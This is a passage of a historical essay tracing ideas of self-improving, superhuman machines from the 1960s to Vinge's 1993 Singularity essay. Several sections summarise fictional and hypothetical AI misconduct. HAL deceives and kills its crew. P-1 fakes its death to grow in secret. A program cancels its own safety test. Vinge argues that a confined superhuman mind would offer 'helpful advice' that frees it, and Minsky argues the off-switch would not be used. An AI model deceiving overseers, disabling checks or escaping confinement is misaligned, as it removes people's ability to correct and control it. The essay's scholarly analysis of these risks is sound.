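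1. Political leaders slowly realise that such a machine is possible, though it would take a major national effort.
2. A nation that has paid for one will want the most from it, so it will use the machine for major decisions of policy.
3. If the government limits the information the machine receives, its decisions will be worse. If it sets no limits, it hands over control of the country.
4. A nation led by a superior intelligence would quickly dominate the world, so sooner or later some nation will build one.
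5. The others must then hand control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a nation that has done so.
6. The process ends with one supreme authority over the whole earth.

Cade's argument requires only one machine cleverer than any government, and the pressure to build it comes from people. No machine in the argument designs another or improves itself.

Whether the pressure is as strong as Cade thought depends on what the leaders want. Some would accept a machine's rule at home in return for dominating the world, and they would build the machine whether or not their rivals did. Others would rather govern their own country than dominate the world on a machine's behalf. They would build one only if they expected a rival to build first, so a treaty could work for them if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Cade assumed that building the machine would take a major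 national effort, which makes checking easier because such an effort is hard to hide. But a single government of the first sort is enough to make all the others nervous.

Cade's last step, from rivalry to a single world authority, is also less secure than the ones before it. If two nations built equally able machines at about the same time, neither would necessarily defeat the other, and the result might be a long stand-off. His argument needs one machine to gain a large and lasting lead. A design loop could produce that lead, since the machine that started first would pull further ahead with each round, but Cade doesn't include one in his argument.

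### *Life* magazine meets Shakey

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine presented the idea of machines that improve their own intelligence to a general audience. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, described a visit to the Stanford Research Institute, where a wheeled robot named Shakey (the magazine left out the "e") was told to push a block off a platform. Its wheels could not climb the platform, so it found a ramp across the room, pushed it into place and drove up.

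Darrach then reported a conversation in which Minsky supposedly said that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself so fast that it would reach genius level within a few months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

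This prediction allowed until 1978 at the latest for a machine of average human intelligence, and no such machine existed by then. It is harder to tell how much of the mistake was Minsky's, because the quotation comes from Darrach's report of what Minsky told him, and Darrach was careless with details. He called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players, although Samuel had said in 1967 that his program still couldn't beat masters.

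Darrach wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable a little wishful, that "give us 15 years" was a common remark, and that all of them agreed such a machine would come. Somebody who expected the machine in 15 years would probably have chosen "20 years" in Michie's poll two years later. About two-thirds of the computer scientists polled chose 50 years or more, so Darrach may have talked mostly to optimists.

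The article gives three different accounts of how a machine might improve, without noting that they differ. In the forecast attributed to Minsky, the machine educates itself. It learns faster than people do, as Turing's immortal machine would have done, but it doesn't change its own design. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who worked with Edward Feigenbaum on computer programs for chemistry, wanted machines to write their own programs. He was tired of the long work of programming a computer for each new problem, and asked whether he could teach it the general rules of programming instead. After some success in chemistry, he expected programs that "write programs that write programs" in any field.

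The researchers at Project MAC, Minsky's group at MIT, reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would be followed fairly soon by one able to design and build a computer much more intelligent than itself, "and so on indefinitely". This is the loop that Good described, and Minsky said he was afraid it could get out of control.

However, the first step of this reasoning has a gap. A machine needs rules about programming and a good deal of chemistry to write a program for a new chemistry problem, but to design a more intelligent computer it needs to know what makes a computer intelligent, which nobody knew in 1970. EURISKO later showed how large the gap was, since it could write useful rules about spaceships but usually introduced bugs when it edited its own code.

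Darrach discussed control more thoroughly. He wrote that a computer could test each important decision for its effect on people, but that a computer able to write programs might write one that cancelled the test. This would require no malice, he said, only "computer creativity overcoming external restraints". Lenat later had the same problem with his program EURISKO.

Minsky doubted that people could rely on the switch, partly for the same reason as Cade. He said that turning off a system that runs the economy or defends the country would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He also thought the Russians were only about three years behind in artificial intelligence and would have the Americans at their mercy if the system were off. Rivalry might therefore drive a nation to build the machine and also keep it from turning the machine off. If people lost control, Minsky added, the machines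 might decide to "keep us as pets". Darrach hoped for reassurance from Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, but Quillian said that if it came to a conflict his loyalties would be with intelligent life "no matter in what medium it may arise".

### What improves itself in the novels

Several novels of the time centred on similar machines. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union each build a supercomputer for defence. Self-improvement only partly explains how the machines take control. They also link up and pool what they know, much as Good had joked in 1962 that they would, and they can enforce their orders because people have already given them control of the missiles. lukeprog describes the novel as an arms race in which one computer improves itself enough to take control of the planet, and says that Cade argued the same thing, but Cade's argument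 doesn't involve self-improvement.

Good advised Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and according to *This week in The History of AI*, so did Minsky. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name draws on Good's ideas about networks. In it, Good and Minsky discover in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically, so that engineers can grow an artificial brain instead of wiring one. HAL, the spaceship's computer, is such a brain. It deceives the crew and kills most of them, but it designs no successor and does not become more intelligent, so the novel does not depict Good's intelligence explosion.

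The program in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) first learns to break into other computers and copies itself onto them, which gives it more equipment but not a better design. Later, according to lukeprog's summary, it has new insights into how to raise its own intelligence. It also learns to protect itself and gather resources, and it fakes its own death to keep growing in secret. Of these novels, *The Adolescence of P-1* comes closest to Good's idea of a machine that improves itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment.

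Lem returned to the subject in *Golem XIV* (1973), in which machines pass the human level just after 2000 through the "invisible evolution of reason". Existing computers provide the surroundings in which new kinds of mind evolve, much faster than people could construct them, so each generation of machines helps to produce the next without designing it. The American military tries to give Golem fixed values, such as loyalty to the national interest and obedience to the President. Golem announces that it has no interest in military supremacy and keeps to this even under threat of dismantling. It doesn't want power either. Brown quotes the novel's line that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave", an objection Wiener had made in almost the same terms in 1960.

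### Christopher Evans and *The Mighty Micro*

Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, brought the idea of ultraintelligent machines to a much wider British public in 1979. His book *The Mighty Micro*, published in the United States as *The Micro Millennium*, was mainly about the microprocessor, a cheap chip that holds the working parts of a computer. A six-part television series followed, but Evans died of cancer that October, aged 48, three weeks before it began.

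According to Jack Shafer's review in Reason, *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, Evans argued that the microprocessor would amplify people's brains as the steam engine had amplified their muscles. Ashby had made a similar comparison for his amplifier, but Evans applied it to machines already on sale, such as calculators and digital watches, and to the factories that would soon depend on them.

A blog post that is also called *The Mighty Micro* (2017), by a reader who went into computing partly because of Evans, lists his four main predictions for the year 2000:

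- The printed word would be almost obsolete.
- Teaching by computer would begin to replace schools and teachers.
- Coins and banknotes would almost have vanished.
- Artificial intelligence would have made substantial and dramatic advances.

Evans was sure of the direction of the changes but accepted that they might take a decade or so longer. He said that ultraintelligent machines, with powers far greater than people's, would come "eventually", so he was more cautious than Good had been in 1965.

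The term was Good's, and so was at least part of the reasoning. Evans died before the series was complete, and its producer, Lawrence Moore, finished it with the help of guests. D'Addario (2013), in *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway*, names Good as one of four people who discussed the future in the last programme. Viewers who had never heard of Good's 1965 paper could therefore hear him speak, after five programmes on what microprocessors would do to work, money and schools.

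Evans's most original idea about self-improvement was that the machines might stop it themselves. Hillary reviewed the paperback in 1981 for the *Press* of Christchurch, which had printed Butler's call for war on the machines in 1863. In the review, *In love with a computer*, Hillary picked out one of Evans's final questions, whether super-intelligent computers would find great intelligence unpleasant and decide to limit their own further development. The question makes sense only if the machines control that development, so Evans had kept the part of the loop in which machines instead of people decide what the next machine will be like.

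This isn't very reassuring, because a machine able to redesign itself could remove the unpleasantness and keep the intelligence. All the machines would also have to decide to stop, since any that carried on would soon be ahead of the rest. If ten machines each had a 90 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all ten would stop would be only about 35 percent. With a hundred machines, it would be about one in 38,000.

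Evans's own case against stopping the computer revolution makes this worse. He held that every country had to take part, and told viewers that those that lagged would become "steadily less competitive", like the countries that had missed the Industrial Revolution. Shafer took the same message from the book. Some unions and poorer industries would ask for restrictions on robots, but businesses all over the world were already choosing microprocessors, and a firm that refused them would fold. But if competition prevents people from stopping, it should also put pressure on machines that compete with one another, or whose owners do. Evans's position required computers to be able to resist that pressure even though countries could not.

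The argument from competition is much better for chips than for ultraintelligent machines. A country that gave up microprocessors would give up cheaper goods in almost every industry, while one that declined to build an ultraintelligent machine would still have all its ordinary machines and would lose only the extra money the new one might have earned. A manufacturer also gains from a chip because it does what he wants, and he couldn't assume that a machine far more intelligent than he was would do the same.

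Evans could have replied that nobody would face such a clear choice. A company would only have to decide whether to buy a computer slightly better than last year's, and each time it would have a good reason to buy. The purchase would seem harmless to competitors that copy it, and a government that wanted to stop would have to say which small improvement was one too many. That makes stopping difficult but not impossible, since governments do set and enforce arbitrary limits, such as speed limits.

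Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Evans argued for going on because a country would otherwise become poor. His claim is more modest and much easier to support, but it only gives a country a reason to keep up with others and doesn't explain why all countries together should want an ultraintelligent machine.

Evans's forecasts had mixed results. The blogger thinks he did better than many commentators allow, because electronic text and payments spread and computers entered schools, though teachers stayed. Evans also expected self-driving cars, robot lawn mowers and a watch that monitors the heart. He was least accurate about leisure, predicting a twenty-hour working week and retirement at fifty. He also overestimated the pace of artificial intelligence. The blogger wrote in 2017 that ultraintelligent machines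 might be as far away as ever. That is harder to defend now that machines write fluent prose and working software, but these advances came some twenty years after Evans's date, and he had allowed a margin of about ten.

### Jastrow's silicon successor

Robert Jastrow, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, also wrote of "ultra-intelligent machines" but gave a different reason to expect them. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay for *Time* magazine in the late 1970s, he wrote that computing power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, while the human brain had not grown in 100,000 years. He concluded that computers would begin to match the brain in the 1990s, work for a while in partnership with the best human minds, and then give way to a new form of intelligent life made of silicon.

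Jastrow's rate gives a millionfold increase between 1946 and 1994. He gives no reason for the rate to change after the machines overtake their human designers. If the trend continued, a machine equal to a brain in 1994 would be ten times as powerful in 2002 and a hundred times in 2010. If the machines designed their own successors, the later increases might come much sooner. Jastrow applied Good's term to a machine produced by an existing trend, which people or their industries could continue without the machines' help.

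Jastrow also gave a second timescale, which doesn't agree with the first. He wrote that, judging by the history of life, the new species would take about a million years to evolve. At a tenfold increase every eight years, that is enough time for 125,000 tenfold increases. Presumably he didn't mean both figures to apply to the same process, but he didn't say which one applies to the machines.

Jastrow said that computers learn better when they are motivated, and cited Samuel's checkers program as proof. He said Samuel "programmed in the will to win" by making the machines look further ahead when they were losing. But Samuel had told Wiener in 1960 that a machine has no will. A rule that lengthens the search in a bad position is an ordinary instruction, and calling it a will doesn't help explain it.

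Jastrow expanded the argument in his book *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), which presents the history of life as a progression towards greater intelligence, with silicon as the next stage. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén had already used a similar plan in a satire, *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), published under the name Olof Johannesson. It runs from the origin of life through human evolution to the age of computers.

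A palaeontologist who reviewed Jastrow's book for The New York Review of Books in April 1982 accepted that enough circuits, connected in the right way, might produce what people call wit and insight, but he rejected Jastrow's account of evolution. He pointed out that bacteria and blue-green algae were the only organisms for five-sixths of the history of life and changed very little in that time. Most many-celled animals are insects, which have done very well without becoming cleverer. He described life as a bush with millions of branches and said Jastrow had followed only the twig that leads to people.

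The reviewer also objected that even a real trend in biology would be no guide to industry, because "computers do not breed". This is fair to Jastrow, who left the reproduction of computers to people. It would be much weaker against Good, whose argument Jastrow left out and could have used in reply. If machines design machines, they do have descendants, and each generation should improve on the last because each designer tries to make something better.

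### Machines that design machines

Clive Sinclair (1984), the British maker of cheap home computers, estimated in *Predictions on our computerized future* that the brain has ten thousand million cells with perhaps a thousand connections each, or ten trillion connections in all. He thought engineers could assemble something equally complex in 10 or 20 years. Making it intelligent might take a long time after that, because somebody would have to find the right software or change the architecture. He wrote that once machines surpassed people, they would be "capable of their own design" and so, in a real sense, able to reproduce.

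Sinclair's forecast is better than Jastrow's because it separates hardware from software, whereas Jastrow expected computers to gain reasoning power as they became more compact. But Sinclair didn't ask whether machines that design themselves would get better at it, and the rest of his article is about robot doctors, tutors and chauffeurs. He compared the people of the future with the free citizens of ancient Athens, whose slaves did the work and left them time for art and science. He did not explain why machines that far surpass their owners and decide on their own construction would go on serving them.

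*Micro Man*, a popular book of the same period, claimed that computers could already design other computers, and that automatic machinery could build them, with very little human help. This was true of some of the work, such as laying out the thousands of connections on a chip. But a program that lays out connections takes over a tedious part of the engineer's job, and the resulting chip is no better at deciding what the next computer should do. The book's more interesting claim is that people build a tool, the tool gives them new ideas, and those ideas change the next tool. This process is close to those described in Butler's article of 1865 and Engelbart's bootstrapping, and it still depends on people.

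The table sorts these works by what does the improving.

| Work | How the machines get better | Design loop |
|---|---|---|
| Lem, *Summa Technologiae* | People imitate evolution | No |
| Cade | They don't need to, one is enough | No |
| Darrach, reporting Project MAC | Each computer designs and builds a cleverer one | Yes |
| Jones, *Colossus* | The machine improves itself and pools knowledge with its rival | In part |
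| *2001* | People grow networks automatically | No |
| Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* | It takes over more computers, then raises its own intelligence | Close to it |
| Lem, *Golem XIV* | New minds evolve inside existing computers | In part, without a designer |
| Evans | Machines decide on their own further development | Implied |
| Jastrow | Computing power follows an existing trend | No |
| Sinclair | Machines design themselves | First step only |
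| *Micro Man* | Computers do part of the design work | No, people stay in it |

According to Fourmilab, a website that reviews books on the subject, discussion of an intelligence explosion was for a long time largely confined to science fiction and the more speculative forecasters. *Life* is a clear exception, and Evans's series is another if his question about machines that limit themselves counts as discussion. Otherwise the judgement is fairly accurate for the self-improvement loop, but not for the broader claim that machines would surpass people, which appeared in *Time* and in a magazine for home-computer owners. Neither Darrach nor Sinclair explained why the second machine's improvements should come more easily than the first's.

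## From growth curves to the Singularity, 1976 to 1993

Good's argument for expecting a runaway included no rate, and Jastrow had estimated one without using that argument. Between 1976 and 1993, three writers came closer to combining the two. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford, used the falling price of computing to predict when machines would match the brain. Ray Solomonoff, who had trained as a physicist and studied how machines could infer general rules from examples, wrote equations for what would happen after that. Vinge then combined the hardware trend with Good's argument and Ulam's word, "singularity".

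### Moravec and the shortage of computing power

In his May 1976 paper *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) blamed the slow progress of artificial intelligence on a shortage of computing power. He thought researchers were wasting years on clever shortcuts because their machines were too slow to try the obvious methods. At the time, he was trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera. His program needed several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures to find out whether a change had helped.

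He compared the problem with flight. A weak engine makes an aircraft extremely hard to design, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the wings later. He also noted that octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved intelligence separately, which suggested to him that its evolution doesn't depend on an improbable accident.

To measure the shortage, Moravec defined computing power by how many different states a machine can reach and how quickly. If it can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its power is log₂N ÷ t bits per second. He applied this to the PDP-10, the standard computer in the field, and to the brain:

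- In a millionth of a second the PDP-10 can carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That is 27 bits, or 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions have the same result, so he reduced the figure to 8.5 million.
- The brain has about 40 billion neurons. If each one is either firing or not, and can change a thousand times a second, the total is 40 trillion bits per second.

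The brain is therefore almost five million times as powerful, though Moravec called it about a million. His second estimate, from eyesight, was similar. He calculated that each second the visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, on a picture of a million points. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut the figure to 100,000 because a program wouldn't need to apply every operation to every part of the picture. Two years later he added that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, which brings the figure for the whole brain back to a million.

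The agreement between the two estimates is less impressive than it looks. The cut from 1.6 million to 100,000 was a guess, and with a different guess the estimates would not have matched. The first estimate also measures unpredictability rather than thought. By that measure, the cubic centimetre of air in Ashby's example, whose molecules produce false equations as readily as true ones, would score far higher than a brain.

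John McCarthy, also at Stanford, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the field's existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the computing power, and thought that present computers might reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He granted that the shortest path might still include Moravec's millionfold increase. Moravec had also written that people already knew brute-force solutions to most of the field's problems, which McCarthy called "simply false".

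His best objection was that if Moravec knew a brute-force method, he could demonstrate it on a single picture. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the methods were known, but it doesn't answer Moravec's point about experiments. A researcher who needed a thousand attempts to find the right method would wait five years for the results on a PDP-10, and less than three minutes on a machine a million times as fast. Moravec also expected such experiments to produce better programming tools, so that the gains "would improve the very systems being used". The gains would then compound, though at this stage people are still running the process.

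### Dates that kept moving

By Moravec's figures, the price of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected it to fall faster for a while, a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, because calculators and digital watches had opened a mass market. In 1976 a thousand dollars would buy a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million such computers, enough to match a brain, would cost a billion dollars. After the thousandfold drop, the same power would cost a million dollars in about 1986. In a second essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) added that human-level machines might reach the price of a pocket calculator 15 years later, in about 2001.

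Moravec soon moved these dates. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he expected a ten-million-dollar computer of sufficient power by the twenty-first century. He also compared technology with evolution. Nature had taken about 300 million years for each step from the first neuron to worms, then to simple vertebrates, then to people. Engineers had taken 30 years for each step from electronic switches to computers, then to semi-intelligent machines, so he expected truly smart machines by 2010. The comparison does not explain why steps that took equally long in nature should be equally hard for engineers.

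According to Vinge, most participants in a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines accepted the estimate in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to produce robots with the movement and senses of a reptile. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted cheap machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s. That was 22 to 31 years away, compared with a forecast of 25 years in 1976.

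Moravec's later data explain part of the delay. An online extract, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, says the computing power that money could buy doubled every two years in the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s. At those rates, it doubled six times in the decade after 1976, growing by a factor of 64 instead of the thousand he had forecast. Researchers could benefit from this growth only if somebody paid for faster machines, and for decades the computers they used for artificial intelligence stayed at about a million instructions a second.

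### Why Moravec wanted to go ahead

In the second essay of 1976, Moravec predicted that once machines equalled people, their owners would employ them to write better programs and design better circuits for machines of the same kind. Each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last. This is the loop Good had described, with a date added for when it would start. Moravec's trend line only extends to the human level, and he gave no figures for how fast machines would improve after that.

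He didn't expect people to keep up with machines, which would cost less to maintain, work without tiring and operate easily in space. Communities with more machines would therefore expand faster, and the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. In 1978 he asked why anyone sane would rush into this, and gave two answers.

One argument was that if the United States stopped developing technology, it would fall to the Soviet army or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision to stop would cease to matter. Cade and Evans had used similar reasoning. This reasoning doesn't show that all countries together should continue developing technology.

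Moravec predicted that if the whole human race stopped developing the technology, it would almost certainly become extinct in the long run. He expected a deadly virus, an asteroid or an invasion from the stars sooner or later, and thought a larger and more capable civilisation would be better able to deal with it. This is a good reason to develop the technology eventually, but not to hurry. If such disasters had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in any year, waiting a century would add a risk of about one in 10,000. Waiting would be safer if people could use the century to reduce the danger from the machines by more than that.

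The argument also depends on who has to survive. Moravec regarded machines as humanity's intellectual offspring and was content for them to inherit the universe. In 1976 he wrote that the machine society "probably should", for its own benefit, take along everything people consider important, including the information in human genes. By 1978 he was saying that it certainly would, though he had added no argument for this.

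For people who wanted to survive in person, Moravec proposed moving the mind into a computer. A robot surgeon would model a clump of about a hundred neurons, connect the model in place of the clump, let the patient check that nothing felt different, and repeat this until a program had replaced the whole brain. The patient could then think a thousand times faster and edit their own program. If this worked, people could join the design loop. But he expected them to borrow so many of one another's memories and skills that separate individuals would gradually disappear.

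### Solomonoff's milestones

In June 1985, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out seven milestones, the first of them already past:

- A: the summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956 that began modern research on artificial intelligence.
- B: a general theory of problem solving.
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns.
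- E: a machine with roughly human ability at problem solving in its own fields, such as mathematics and science.
- F: machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- G: machines with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff called C a critical point, which earlier attempts had not reached. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to make their General Problem Solver improve its own methods. Lenat hadn't got EURISKO to devise good heuristics for itself, though Solomonoff described him as optimistic and still working on it. Solomonoff thought B was the main obstacle and might take 1 to 50 years, more probably 2 to 25. After that, he expected C and D to take five to ten years, E a few more, and F about another ten.

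Solomonoff expected F to follow E fairly soon because, although educating the first intelligent machine would be expensive, its owners could cheaply copy its memory to the next one. He assumed that ten thousand such machines would together match the world's creative computer scientists, of whom he thought there were several thousand at most.

### The equation and its infinity

Solomonoff's model has three quantities. The size of the research community, people and machines together, is *c*. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is annual spending on new machines, on a scale where *R* = 1 would buy machines equal to the entire human community in one year at the starting price. He then assumed:

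1. dc/dt = R*x*. The community grows by whatever the year's money buys.
2. d(ln *x*)/dt = A*c*. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community.

Since the price was halving every four years with human researchers alone, A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. If machines doubled the size of the community, the price would halve every two years instead. Together, the two equations give:

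dc/dt = A(*c*² − 1)/2 + R

The square produces the infinity. In ordinary exponential growth, a community twice as large grows twice as fast and takes as long to double again. Here, once *c* is large, a community twice as large grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to a finite total, like the ever shorter rounds near the beginning of this account, so *c* passes every finite number by a definite date.

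Solomonoff put that date at 4.62 years from the start for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38, so his figures were slightly too high.) A hundredfold cut in spending delays the infinity by only about 17 years.

To attach calendar dates, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, they would cost 100 million dollars in 2025, the year in which he started the equations. Spending ten million dollars a year makes *R* equal to 0.1, so the infinity comes 11 years later, in 2036.

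The growth is slow for most of that time. After five years the community hasn't quite doubled. After ten it is about 12 times its original size, and it reaches a hundred times only about six weeks before the end. The owners spend less than 110 million dollars altogether, which buys an unlimited number of researchers because the price of computing falls to zero.

### Weakening the assumption

Solomonoff warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he claimed only that growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely. He said the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Past falls in price had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to lower prices by several more powers of ten, but beyond that he had only "a faith based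 on performance of the past".

The table keeps his spending at *R* = 0.1 and changes only the second equation.

| How fast computing gets cheaper | Community after ten years | Years to a hundredfold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the community (Solomonoff) | 11.6 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| In proportion to the square root of the community | 4.8 | 16.2 | 17.9 |
| Price halves every four years, however large the community | 3.7 | 29.7 | Never |
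| In proportion to the community, but each researcher's contribution halves whenever the price halves | 3.3 | 36.0 | Never |

In the second row, extra researchers get in one another's way, so a community four times as large makes progress only twice as fast. This delays the infinity by seven years but doesn't prevent it. In the third, machines are no use as researchers, and growth is only exponential. In the fourth, the machines are as useful as Solomonoff assumed, but growth is still only exponential because the remaining discoveries keep getting harder. If each researcher's contribution fell by any constant proportion smaller than a half at each halving of the price, growth would again reach infinity, though it might take much longer. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the next improvement gets harder to find, and Solomonoff had no data on that.

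The last few months covered by his equations are also physically implausible. When the community is a hundred times its original size, the price of computing has to halve every two weeks. By then it has fallen by a factor of almost 9,000 since the beginning of the period the equations cover, on top of the thousandfold fall in the forty years before. A hundred times as many researchers might design a new chip in two weeks, but they would still have to build the factory, test the chips and deliver them.

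The date also depends heavily on the halving time. If the price falls tenfold every five years, as Moravec has it, it halves every 18 months. With that figure and Solomonoff's other numbers, the forty-year wait shrinks to 15 years and the last stage to less than six, which puts the infinity in about 2006.

The equations don't require any machine to be more intelligent than a person, because *c* measures only total research capacity. Solomonoff partly corrected for this in an afterthought. He thought that a machine *n* times as large would do much more than *n* times as much science, because its parts can share everything they know, while scientists have to talk to each other. The equations also leave out improvements in programs. They begin after the general theory of problem solving exists, so the seemingly exact part of the forecast depends on a discovery that Solomonoff could date only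 to within 50 years.

He didn't think people were ready for the result. He listed the main advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He wanted the machines to explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use any they couldn't understand.

The machines could also predict the results of policies, but Solomonoff saw that sometimes either of two predictions would come true if published, for example that many people would be hurt or that nobody would. Choosing which one to publish would then decide what happened, so the machine would need ethical guidelines, or a person would have to choose. He considered that people might bias the machine's answers, but not that the machine might do so itself.

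### Vinge's fiction and Minsky's afterword

Vinge had been writing about enhanced minds since "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), which he later cited as an example of a direct link between a brain and a computer. His novella *True Names* came out in 1981, when the internet had a couple of hundred host machines, according to the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview that *Wired* first ran in 1995, Kelly (2010) describes the novella's setting as a visual cyberspace where people hide behind elaborate identities and mix with automata. Vinge later cited the story for the idea of an artificial mind equal to a person's that runs on weak hardware and so thinks very slowly. McCarthy had told Moravec much the same thing, that a lack of power might make a machine slow but not stupid.

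*Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky 1984) appeared in the novel's 1984 edition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list it with Good's papers among earlier discussions of how human-level machines might lead to far more capable ones. Minsky observes that people drive cars without knowing how the engine works, and go about their lives without knowing how they themselves work. He thought they manage almost always by analogy, treating strange things as though they resembled familiar ones. If so, people will have trouble foreseeing what a mind unlike any they know will do. Vinge ran into this difficulty in 1993, when he asked what would happen a month or two after the Singularity and admitted that he had only analogies to offer.

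The *Omni* article of January 1983 appeared between the novella and this edition. Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* followed in 1986, with his own afterword.

### What the 1993 essay took from others

Vinge's 1993 essay took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good, whose paragraph on it he quoted, and the hardware trend from *Mind Children*. The word "singularity" had appeared in Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, but Vinge changed its meaning by making greater-than-human intelligence its essence. Without such intelligence, he thought, accelerating progress would produce only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The single year of inventions that Solomonoff had asked his readers to imagine looks much like this glut, except that superhuman machines might be producing it.

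Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The complaint is fair to the paragraph he quoted, where Good covers the problem of control in half a sentence about docility, but not to Good's work as a whole. Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race in 1959 and had described in 1970 how a machine might manoeuvre its opponents into prison, though Vinge cited neither text.

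Vinge also recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", though he couldn't find where Good had published it. The rule was to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. It would suit an intelligence explosion, in which every machine except the last would have a superior. But as Vinge noted, it's hard to say what anyone gains by following it, since a successor has no obvious reason to reward a predecessor for having been kind to people.

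### Four routes and a window of dates

Good had considered machines and, as a fallback, specially bred geniuses. Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
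- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge called the approach using networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of developing a mind in humans. He proposed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, decision systems that both give users guidance and take it from them, and better use of the internet, which he thought might bring the Singularity before anything else. These proposals resemble Engelbart's tools, though Engelbart was not aiming at a Singularity.

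He had hoped this route would be safer because people would take part in it, but he gave up that hope. One of his reviewers pointed out that the route could create a sinister elite. Evolution has also made people see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced person.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had for thirty years been promising artificial intelligence within the next thirty.

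He also described how he might be wrong. At the 1992 workshop, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the second group was right, there might never be a Singularity. But at Moravec's rate of tenfold every five years, even that gap would close in fifty years, so progress in hardware would also have to stop. Vinge wrote that it might, because the curves would level off in the early 2000s if people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. This is close to Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, and it makes the hardware trend depend on machines doing some of the design.

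### The case against confinement

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge rejected both methods. He argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free.

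A difference of that size gives the prisoner nearly two years to think for every minute of the masters' time. This is a huge advantage in planning but a smaller one in knowledge, because the prisoner learns about the outside world only as fast as the masters supply data. The masters can also refuse any advice they don't understand, as Solomonoff recommended, but they would then lose most of what they built the machine for. Vinge's example therefore shows that a confined machine is hard to use both fully and safely. This is weaker than his claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

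He called this kind of mind, a human one that merely runs fast, weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in quality, and he asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever produce a human insight. This is a problem for forecasts based on computing power, including part of his own. A faster chip can turn a human-level mind into a weakly superhuman one, but if the dog comparison holds, speed alone won't make a strongly superhuman one.

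Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. For the same reason, he expected that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. His argument assumes that buyers can't tell, or don't care, that an unrestricted machine might turn on them. If it did, its greater ability would be of no use to them.

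### What was new in 1993

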